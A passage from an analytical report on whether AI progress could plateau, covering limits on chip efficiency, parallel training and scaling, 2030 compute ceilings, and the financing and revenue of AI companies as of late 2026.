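| Shorter number formats | 32× | Very little, since numbers are down to 4 bits |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | Hardly at all |
| Better manufacturing process | 3× | Yes, but more slowly |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | Perhaps, if models tolerate more zeros |
| Larger chip | 2× | Yes, but cost and power rise with it |

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes much smaller circuits, because a multiplier's transistor count grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. From 4 bits, they could halve the length only twice more, to a single bit.

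Specialised instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules, twenty times the energy of a simple multiply-and-add. Nvidia's tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which reduces this overhead to between 16 and 22 percent of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing the remaining overhead would therefore save little.

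Nvidia made the B200 larger by packaging together two pieces of silicon, each about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size that chip-printing machines can make. It could join more, but buyers pay for all the silicon and the power to run it, so joining pieces raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar.

Dally still expects another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but he works for the company that sells the chips, and he gave no date. His breakdown may also understate the role of smaller transistors, which made room for the tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all progress in 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. But that study measured 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, so it left out the two largest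 sources of gain on Dally's list. Progress without them is much slower, with the raw number of operations per second rising by only about 20 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved on the H100 without much smaller transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, makes both on versions of the same process. The doubling of price-performance after mid-2024 therefore came mainly from design, packaging and pricing. Epoch AI's measure multiplies the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers used, so using shorter numbers does not by itself increase it. However, Nvidia designed the later Blackwell chip, the GB300, to be faster than its predecessor specifically at 4-bit arithmetic, so buyers who use 8-bit numbers gain less than the series implies.

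### Physical limits and the dates they imply

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary chips could become. In their model, an operation uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

*E* = *N* × *Q* + *N* × *C* × *L* × *V*²

*N* is the number of transistors that switch, each charging one wire, and *Q* is the energy per switch. *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre, *L* its average length and *V* the supply voltage. The researchers drew values at random from plausible ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for *V* and 30 to 3,000 for *N*. Their central estimate of the limit was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, and one standard deviation was a factor of five in either direction. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years from the H100's release in 2022, chips will reach this limit in about 2043, or in about 2037 if the limit is five times lower.

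Chips may reach an efficiency limit sooner than this estimate suggests, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Reading main memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching a 16-bit number uses about 500 times as much energy as a calculation with it. Electricity for running an H100 for five years now costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. But if chips became ten times cheaper for the same performance and used as much power as before, buyers would pay as much for electricity as for hardware. A limit on efficiency would then also slow improvements in price-performance.

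Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor, already limits AI chips. To produce each piece of text, a chip must read the model's active weights from memory, and it does little arithmetic on each weight unless it serves many users at once. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, calculates that low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Nvidia's Rubin generation, while bandwidth rose only 11-fold. Chips have still become better at running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting only operations can therefore overstate or understate progress.

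Designers can avoid some accesses to main memory by storing data on the processor, in a type of memory called SRAM. But SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. A cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020 and the main version of its 3-nanometre process. The 2-nanometre process, in production since late 2025, made the cell somewhat smaller. Because the rest of the chip shrinks faster, SRAM accounts for a growing share of the chip's area and cost.

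*Predicting GPU Performance* gives the earliest date for a plateau. It assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past rate until they are roughly as small as an atom, which happens around 2030 in the median case. Designers can then add cores for about three more years before progress stops. The full range is 2027 to 2035. The forecast's weakness is that it extrapolates the names of manufacturing processes, which no longer describe the spacing of transistors. In a "3-nanometre" chip, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. The 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems projected that this distance would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank as much, density would rise by about 60 percent in fifteen years. Progress is therefore likely to slow earlier and more gradually, rather than stop suddenly in the early 2030s.

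Chipmakers' plans also show small improvements. In April 2025 TSMC announced that its A14 process, due in 2028, would fit over 20 percent more logic transistors into the same area than its 2-nanometre process, and use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. That is about 7 percent more density a year, compared with 41 percent if density doubled every two years. The power saving would raise computation per watt by up to about 13 percent a year. Nvidia plans a new generation of AI chips every year or two, so most of the improvement in each generation will have to come from something other than new manufacturing processes.

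Forecasts of physical limits have a mixed record. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, from the 1990s, put the minimum length of a conventional transistor's channel at about 100 nanometres, and chipmakers soon passed it. Taur (2002) thought a 25-nanometre design was probably near the limit. Channels in the newest chips are 10 to 20 nanometres long, so he was nearly right about length, but density kept rising well after that. Chipmakers turned the channel into an upright fin, which leaked far less current, and packed the other parts more tightly. The forum essay *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues that claimed limits often greatly understate how much denser chips could become. Its author had also expected slower progress than the data then showed.

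### A slower trend, with no plateau so far

Density and computation per watt are taking longer to double, but they have not reached a plateau, where the doublings would nearly stop. Even a doubling every three years gives a tenfold improvement in a decade. Price-performance does not clearly show even a slowdown. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an Epoch AI estimate that better chips account for only about 27 percent of the growth in training compute. The distinction between a slowdown and a plateau matters because a modest slowdown in chips would remove only part of that share.

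A plateau would be hard to recognise at first, because growth in price-performance can also slow between chip generations. It was only 6 percent a year in the six quarters before Blackwell arrived, so it would take at least one disappointing generation to tell a plateau from an ordinary pause. The quarterly series ends in 2025, before Rubin could affect it, so it cannot rule out a plateau that began in 2026.

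The risk of a plateau is greater in the 2030s, when shorter number formats and specialised instructions will offer little further improvement. Progress would then depend more on manufacturing, where planned improvements are small, or on a different kind of device. Ho and colleagues excluded several candidates from their limit, including chips that calculate inside memory, optical connections, and reversible circuits that recover energy instead of losing it as heat. Stacking transistors in layers would raise density without shrinking them, but would make heat harder to remove.

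None of the measurements can show whether any of these replacements will succeed. The fin-shaped transistor took over a decade to go from the laboratory in the late 1990s to Intel's processors in 2012, even though it used silicon and much of the existing equipment. A replacement that has to be in mass production by the mid-2030s probably exists in a laboratory already, but a working prototype is little evidence that factories could make billions of them cheaply.

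## Studies of how far AI can grow by adding more machines

Whether adding more chips could make up for a hardware plateau depends partly on engineering, because chips that share a training run spend some of their time exchanging results. It also depends on how many chips factories can make and on who pays for the chips and their electricity.

### How developers spread one training run over many chips

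A language model learns from text in batches. For each batch, the chips calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it would have predicted the text slightly better. They then apply the adjustment before starting the next batch. A large training run can take a million of these steps, and each can start only when the one before is finished, so the chips must divide the work within a step.

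In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. They then combine their adjustments so all the copies stay identical. In tensor parallelism, chips split each matrix multiplication, the basic calculation of a neural network, and add up their partial results. They have to do this at every layer, so developers usually keep it within one server, where connections are fastest.

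In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip, as on an assembly line. This moves little data, but chips wait while the line fills and empties. If the line has *N* stages and the developer cuts the batch into *m* pieces, each chip is idle for this fraction of the time:

(*N* − 1) / (*N* − 1 + *m*)

When a model is split into eight stages and each batch of training data into eight pieces, chips are idle 47 percent of the time. Splitting the batch into 64 pieces reduces this to 10 percent, but smaller pieces are less efficient because a chip may have to read its part of the model from memory again for each one. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that very large runs need less communication if they combine different ways of splitting the work across chips, because each becomes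 less efficient as developers rely on it more.

### Why extra chips add less and less

Amdahl's law gives the most that parallel work can speed up a fixed task. If a share *s* of the task has to happen in sequence and *N* chips divide the rest equally, the speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If 1 percent of a task is sequential, 100 chips do it 50 times faster than one chip, 1,000 chips do it 91 times faster and 10,000 chips 99 times faster. No number of chips can do it more than 100 times faster.

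Developers lose less than this if they use the extra chips to train a larger model, because the parallel part of the work then grows too. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured both situations on Nvidia H100 chips in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). When they gave each chip the same amount of work and went from 128 chips to 2,048, each chip's output fell by 37 percent, so sixteen times as many chips did about ten times as much work. Power per chip fell by only 6 percent, so each word of training text took about 50 percent more energy. When they kept the total batch size fixed and went from 16 chips to 256, the chips dropped from 40 percent of their theoretical speed to less than 15 percent, so sixteen times as many chips did less than six times as much work.

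The model in these tests had only 7 billion parameters, and larger models give chips more to calculate between exchanges of data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports about 80 percent efficiency for a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 chips of a Swiss supercomputer, after engineers changed the model, the communication software and the network settings. The losses therefore depend partly on engineering skill. Larger clusters also break down more often, as *TRANSIT* (2026) points out. If a chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 26 minutes.

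Data parallelism also has a limit. A larger batch makes each adjustment more accurate, so the run needs fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra accuracy hardly helps. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical batch size as the point where a run needs 20 percent more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. In the paper's experiments, the critical batch size depended on the amount of training text and hardly at all on the size of the model. When the text and the model size both doubled, it grew by about 39 percent, so the run still needed 44 percent more steps, taken one after another. The largest model tested had 1.2 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger.

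The sequential steps set a final limit, because each takes a minimum time however many chips work on it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that one matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. Each training step goes forwards and then backwards through the model, so a model with 100 blocks of layers and two multiplications per block needs 400 multiplications in sequence, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds. A 90-day run then has time for about 2.2 billion steps. If each batch contains 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), the model can learn from 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it could have 430 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations. This agrees with the paper's hard limit of around 10³¹.

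Chips would lose much of their efficiency well before that. With 2024 equipment, the limited capacity of the connections starts to reduce efficiency in training runs of about 10²⁸ operations. Extra chips still help beyond that point, but a cluster eight times larger might do only four times as much work. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. If runs grew fivefold each year, they would reach 10²⁸ in 2027 and 10³¹ in 2031.

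These dates are rough because the limits depend on the square of uncertain quantities such as the batch size. Zhang and colleagues measured somewhat faster batch growth than the paper assumes, which would raise the limits. Developers could also raise them by building wider models with fewer layers or buying better connections. But better connections would raise the hard limit at most a hundredfold, so going beyond that would require fundamental changes in method.

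### Training at several sites and running many copies

A developer that cannot get enough electricity in one place can train one model across several data centres. The method DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites share results. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo could cut communication more than a hundredfold and produce models at least as good as those from ordinary training. *DiLoCoX* (2025) extended the approach to models with over 100 billion parameters on poorly connected clusters.

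Larger models may be easier to train over the internet. According to *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for doing so, the computation per token grows with the cube of a model's width, while the data passed between stages grows only in proportion to the width. The paper covers tests of just two configurations and does not present a general law.

The distance between data centres limits the size of a training run less than the capacity of the fibre connecting them. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024), Epoch AI considers American data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each training step takes two trips around the loop, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, that would allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ operations. Epoch AI expected the fibre to have enough capacity for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 ×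 10³¹ operations by 2030, and more fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

Running a finished model is much easier to scale than training one. Copies that work for different users do not need to exchange data, so twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. Separate copies can also share the work in training methods where a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. During a plateau, developers could keep increasing how much work AI does, even if they struggled to train larger models. But Amdahl's law also applies to copies of a model, so a thousand copies cannot finish a project a thousand times sooner if its experiments have to follow one another.

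### How much growth would survive a plateau

Epoch AI's growth rates are fivefold a year for training compute and 1.49-fold for price-performance, which leaves about 3.4-fold for higher spending. The shares in this table are logarithmic, because growth rates multiply:

| Case | Growth in training compute per year | Share of the trend that remains | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 5× | 100% | 4.3 years |
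| Chips stop improving, spending keeps its pace | 3.4× | 75% | 5.7 years |
| Spending stops growing, chips keep improving | 1.5× | 25% | 17 years |

On these figures, a winter that only froze spending would slow the growth of training compute three times as much as a complete hardware plateau. A real winter would cut spending, which would slow growth even more.

This is only arithmetic on two series that cover different periods, training compute since 2020 and price-performance since 2023. The 49 percent rate comes from years when buyers were switching to a much better chip. An earlier Epoch AI analysis used 35 percent, and at that rate a plateau would remove 19 percent of the growth instead of 25 percent. The fivefold rate is uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. The calculation also assumes that spending would keep growing at the same pace after chips stopped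 improving.

### The ceilings for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a training run could be in 2030 if someone was willing to pay for it. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

| Constraint | What could be available by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across the United States | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one run | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
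| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | Batches that grow with the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the constraints together, the study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, was likely to be feasible. Power would probably limit growth first, followed by the supply of chips.

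This result assumes better chips. The study started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts, and considered a training run 5,000 times larger. It assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that shorter number formats would halve the power needed, and that the run would last three times as long. Under these assumptions, the run would need about 6 gigawatts. Without the more efficient chips, it would need about 22 gigawatts. That is more than any single site could supply, according to the study, and nearly three times its central estimate of what one company could assemble across the country.

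Developers could pay for the power, but might not get it in time. The study estimated that building and running gas power stations for every chip would add only about 20 percent to the cost of the hardware. It projected a rise to 40 percent by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient. In a plateau, neither price nor efficiency would change, so the share would stop rising. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines in the United States take about ten, and new power stations had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

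The supply of chips has grown faster than the study's projection required. By the study's estimate, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 100 million H100 equivalents worldwide, if one laboratory could get a fifth of them. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and at recent growth rates the total would pass 100 million during 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

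The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, but continuing the trend would take about 6 million by then. Unless somebody builds a larger site than Hyperion, growth at single sites will slow in 2027, and developers will have more reason to train across several sites.

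### Two ways to outgrow the supply of chips

The AI chips sold each quarter add 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, while training compute grows fivefold a year. Training compute has outgrown the supply of chips partly because training runs last longer and partly because the leading laboratories have taken a larger share of the chips, and both trends have limits.

The duration of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Developers commit to the chips and methods available when a run begins, so longer runs use older ones. If chips and methods together improve at a steady rate *g*, and the model has to be ready on a fixed date, starting *t* years before that date gives a result proportional to *t* × e^(−*gt*), which is greatest when *t* = 1/*g*. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6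 months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If chips stopped improving, developers would have less reason to wait before starting, and the best length would rise to about 11 months. Longer runs would therefore partly offset a hardware plateau, but only through a one-time increase of about a quarter in training time.

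After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate. Longer runs multiply training compute by 1.4 each year and larger clusters multiply it by 2.4, which together produce the 3.4-fold yearly growth that does not come from better chips.

The leading laboratories still have room to increase their share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of all AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably had less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled. Laboratories can also take over chips that others have already installed,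 as when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

In the article's simple illustration, two laboratories together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share reaches 40 percent after about two and a half years and roughly 80 percent after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the total, unless they pay for the whole industry to expand faster. To keep growing fourfold a year, even with better chips, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the article, this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Its estimates of each laboratory's share are tentative, since only OpenAI has published its total power capacity.

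### Longer waits for larger projects

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. A laboratory can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. An ordinary AI data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power station takes two to three. A project of about $300 billion requires chip makers to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

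These lead times matter because investors usually want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI's spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI calculated that the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if the trend continued, but around 2035 if lead times lengthened.

Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Developers can also shorten some projects. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and gigawatt sites now take about two years, near the low end of the estimate. But sales of new computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the sixfold jump of 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations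 of chips. The argument is stronger for the next tenfold increase than for the last one, because construction is much harder to speed up for new chip factories than for other buildings.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov combined the limits on money and data in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online essay. He calculated that the computing power of a leading training system grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while its cost rose 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the first figure just about plausible, but not the second unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stopped rising, growth would come only from better chips and would fall to 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years,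 until about 2050.

Nesov also expects a shortage of text. Many newer models use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. This saves computation, but these models learn best from more text, perhaps 240 tokens for each parameter in use instead of 20. A model trained on the $140 billion system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have only 100 trillion good tokens and would have to repeat them 14 times, but repetition works well only up to about five times. Epoch AI's 2030 study also counted images and video and assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so its range for data may be too generous for models of this kind.

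Nesov's date of 2050 depends heavily on the growth rate after spending levels off. At the more recent figure of 49 percent a year for price-performance growth, the same increase would take 19 years. One commenter expected chip production to keep growing even with less investment and put growth at 56 percent a year, which gives 17 years. Others pointed out that Nvidia's profit margin could shrink, but Nesov replied that removing it would save less than three years.

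Flat spending would also add to the stock of chips for some time. Suppose a laboratory has tripled its purchases every year and then holds them constant. When purchases level off, its stock equals one and a half years of purchases at that level, so it grows by 67 percent in the next year, 40 percent in the year after and 29 percent in the third, even if the new chips are no better. Growth would therefore slow over several years instead of dropping immediately to the rate of chip improvement.

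The essay also left open whether training models to reason would produce new abilities or only bring out existing ones. The rapid progress of reasoning models since then makes the second possibility less likely. That weakens the essay's suggestion that AI might stall for decades, but not its calculation that spending cannot keep growing at this rate without much larger revenues.

### How long more machines could replace better ones

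A hardware plateau would slow the growth of the world's total computing power more than the growth of individual training runs. New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.49 and higher spending a factor of about 1.7, which matches the 70 percent a year by which the large cloud companies have been increasing their investment. Without better chips, new capacity would grow only about 1.7-fold a year, a logarithmic rate 44 percent lower. Training runs would lose only a quarter of their logarithmic growth rate as long as the leading laboratories can keep increasing their share of the chips.

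Laboratories could not increase their training compute faster than the world's AI capacity for long. To grow 3.4-fold a year while world capacity grew 1.7-fold, a laboratory would have to double its share every year or use more of its chips for training. A laboratory that started with an eighth of the world's AI compute could double its share only three times, and its rivals would be trying to do the same. Adding machines could therefore keep training compute growing close to 3.4-fold a year for perhaps two or three years after chips stopped improving. Growth would then fall towards 1.7-fold a year, and lower once investors stopped increasing their spending.

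Fully replacing the lost improvement would cost far more. If the plateau began in 2027, with $1 trillion of AI investment that year, the industry would have to spend $2.5 trillion in 2028 and $6.3 trillion in 2029, about 6 percent of world output, to keep new capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. After five years without better chips, computing power would cost about seven times what it would have if price-performance had kept improving by 49 percent a year. However, old chips would stay competitive until they wore out, which would save some of the money now spent on replacing them.

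The same computing power would also need three to five times as much electricity as it would if chips had kept improving, depending on whether their efficiency would have risen 28 or 40 percent a year. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the total was 30 gigawatts and grew 1.7-fold a year in step with computing power, it would reach almost 150 gigawatts after three years, nearly a third of average US generation in 2023.

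## Market and supply evidence on whether the build-out could collapse

Whether spending on AI keeps growing depends mostly on a few very large companies. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend between $720 and $740 billion for the year, although Microsoft's part of that appears to cover its financial year to June 2027. NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?* gives a forecast of $1.04 trillion for the same four companies in 2027. The bank UBS, which counts more companies, expects $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Although UBS tells its clients to stay invested,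 it expects growth to drop to 7 percent in 2028, from the recent 70 percent a year.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta no longer earn enough to cover this spending. Together they had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank expects the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. The weakest borrowers are the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. The Week's *The AI bubble* puts the debts of the listed neoclouds at $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue.

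### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

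The level for September is more certain, because OpenAI reported about $50 billion in October. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, describes the $70 billion figure as a year-end projection in *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

Anthropic's figures are better evidence because they come from its filings with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but most of this was an accounting entry. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes became a larger liability as the company's value rose. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was only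 $693 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (press reports of an investor presentation) | $17 billion (company filing) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion (press reports differ) | $0.6 billion (company figure) |
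| Annualised revenue | $50 billion in November (unnamed sources) | $68 billion (third quarter times four) |
| Cash and similar holdings | Over $130 billion at the end of September (company statement) | $131 billion before the share sale, which raised $81 billion |
| Long-term commitments, mostly for computing | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report) | $895 billion, about half of it due through 2030 (company filing) |

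PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the lower figure for OpenAI's operating loss, and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) gives the higher one, from the Financial Times. The figure for Anthropic's cash holdings comes from Mowshowitz's reading of its filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

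OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its reserves would last about three years at that rate. But its computing contracts average roughly $180 billion a year until the end of the decade, so it needs either several times its present revenue or much more money from investors.

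### How a funding winter would unfold

A funding winter could begin without any technical failure if companies that borrowed to buy chips earned too little to repay their loans. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it over five years at 7 percent interest, which costs $2.44 billion a year. It rents out the chips for $3.5 billion a year and spends $0.7 billion running them, which leaves $2.8 billion for its lenders. At 12 percent interest, its payments would rise to $2.77 billion, which it could barely cover. If rents fell by 15 percent, it would have less than $2.3 billion and could not pay even at 7 percent. Rents matter more than interest in this invented example because chips lose value quickly, so lenders want full repayment within a few years.

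After a default, the lenders would rent out the chips for whatever they could get, which would lower the rent that every other owner could charge. New loans would become expensive or impossible to get. Neoclouds would cancel orders, and chip makers would have less money to invest in AI companies. This last effect could be large. The Week cites an estimate by the Bank for International Settlements that AI companies themselves supplied over half of the investment the sector received from 2021 to 2025. For example, Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

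Borrowing had become more expensive by late 2026. Since October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have had to pay a larger premium over the yield on safe bonds. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private lenders were choosing data-centre deals more carefully. Elon Musk claimed that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, but he has a stake in the matter because his company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds. The large companies had not begun to cancel orders on any scale.

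AI laboratories short of money would probably cut research before services to paying customers. The online essay *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that a fall in the stock market would lead to such cuts. The essay responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years, and dates from when investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion. It argues that a project to build an AI researcher earns nothing until it succeeds, so investors who wanted profits would push companies towards products such as customer-service agents, and progress would slow.

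OpenAI has since introduced advertising and pursued business customers, much as the essay predicted. But products and research have turned out to overlap more than the author assumed. Software developers are Anthropic's largest group of customers, and the coding tools they pay for also speed up AI research. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan. A funding shortage would therefore hurt research with no early commercial use more than it would hurt work on automated programming.

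### Whether revenue can catch up

In early 2023, people who expected an AI winter argued that chatbots made too many mistakes for most business uses and cost several times as much per question as a web search. OpenAI was then hoping for $1 billion of revenue in 2024. Based on reported third-quarter figures, it now takes in that much in about nine days. Those objections were wrong as predictions of an early collapse. Today's pessimists mostly accept that people want AI, but doubt that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres.

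The Week cites a Brookings Institution projection of $10 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of US national income a year. Mint's *AI capex projected at 3.6% of US GDP* puts the dotcom boom at 1.1 percent and nineteenth-century railways at 2.2 percent. To justify such spending, AI companies would need an estimated $3.5 trillion of annual revenue by 2032. That is about thirty times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to grow by 76 percent a year for six years to supply it alone. The required growth rate is lower for the whole industry, because other companies also sell AI, but nobody has published a reliable total for current AI revenue.

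The Bank of England called share prices "stretched" in November 2026 and warned that trouble in one part of AI finance was increasingly likely to spread. It estimates that companies using AI have become only 0.5 percent more productive over three years. This average includes many companies that barely use AI, but it gives little support to a forecast of trillions in revenue.

The best evidence against a collapse is that demand for computing power is still rising fast. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 103 percent at Google Cloud and 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure. A quarter of US businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13 percent a year earlier. UBS expects delays and mergers among the neoclouds, but they account for only 8 percent of its estimate of AI capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80 percent, and most of them have large businesses that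 do not depend on AI.

Governments might also step in, since neither the United States nor China wants to fall behind, but their past support has been small compared with private spending. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside about $53 billion for semiconductors, less than the four large companies now spend in a month. A government could keep a few laboratories running, but replacing private investment would take far more money. Politics can also discourage investment. Mint's article links a fall in AI shares in early November to fears that a Democratic Congress would restrict data centres.

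A useful threshold for an AI winter is a fall of at least half in annual AI investment. Several of the five largest spenders would have to cut back together to cause a fall that large; bankruptcies among neoclouds or the failure of OpenAI alone would not be enough. A recession could lead to such cuts, and large cuts could themselves cause a recession, because AI investment contributed 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1 percent US growth in the year to September 2026, according to NDTV Profit. Failures among weaker companies therefore seem more likely than a halving of investment, although the figures don't support a precise probability.

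### What share prices reveal about capability

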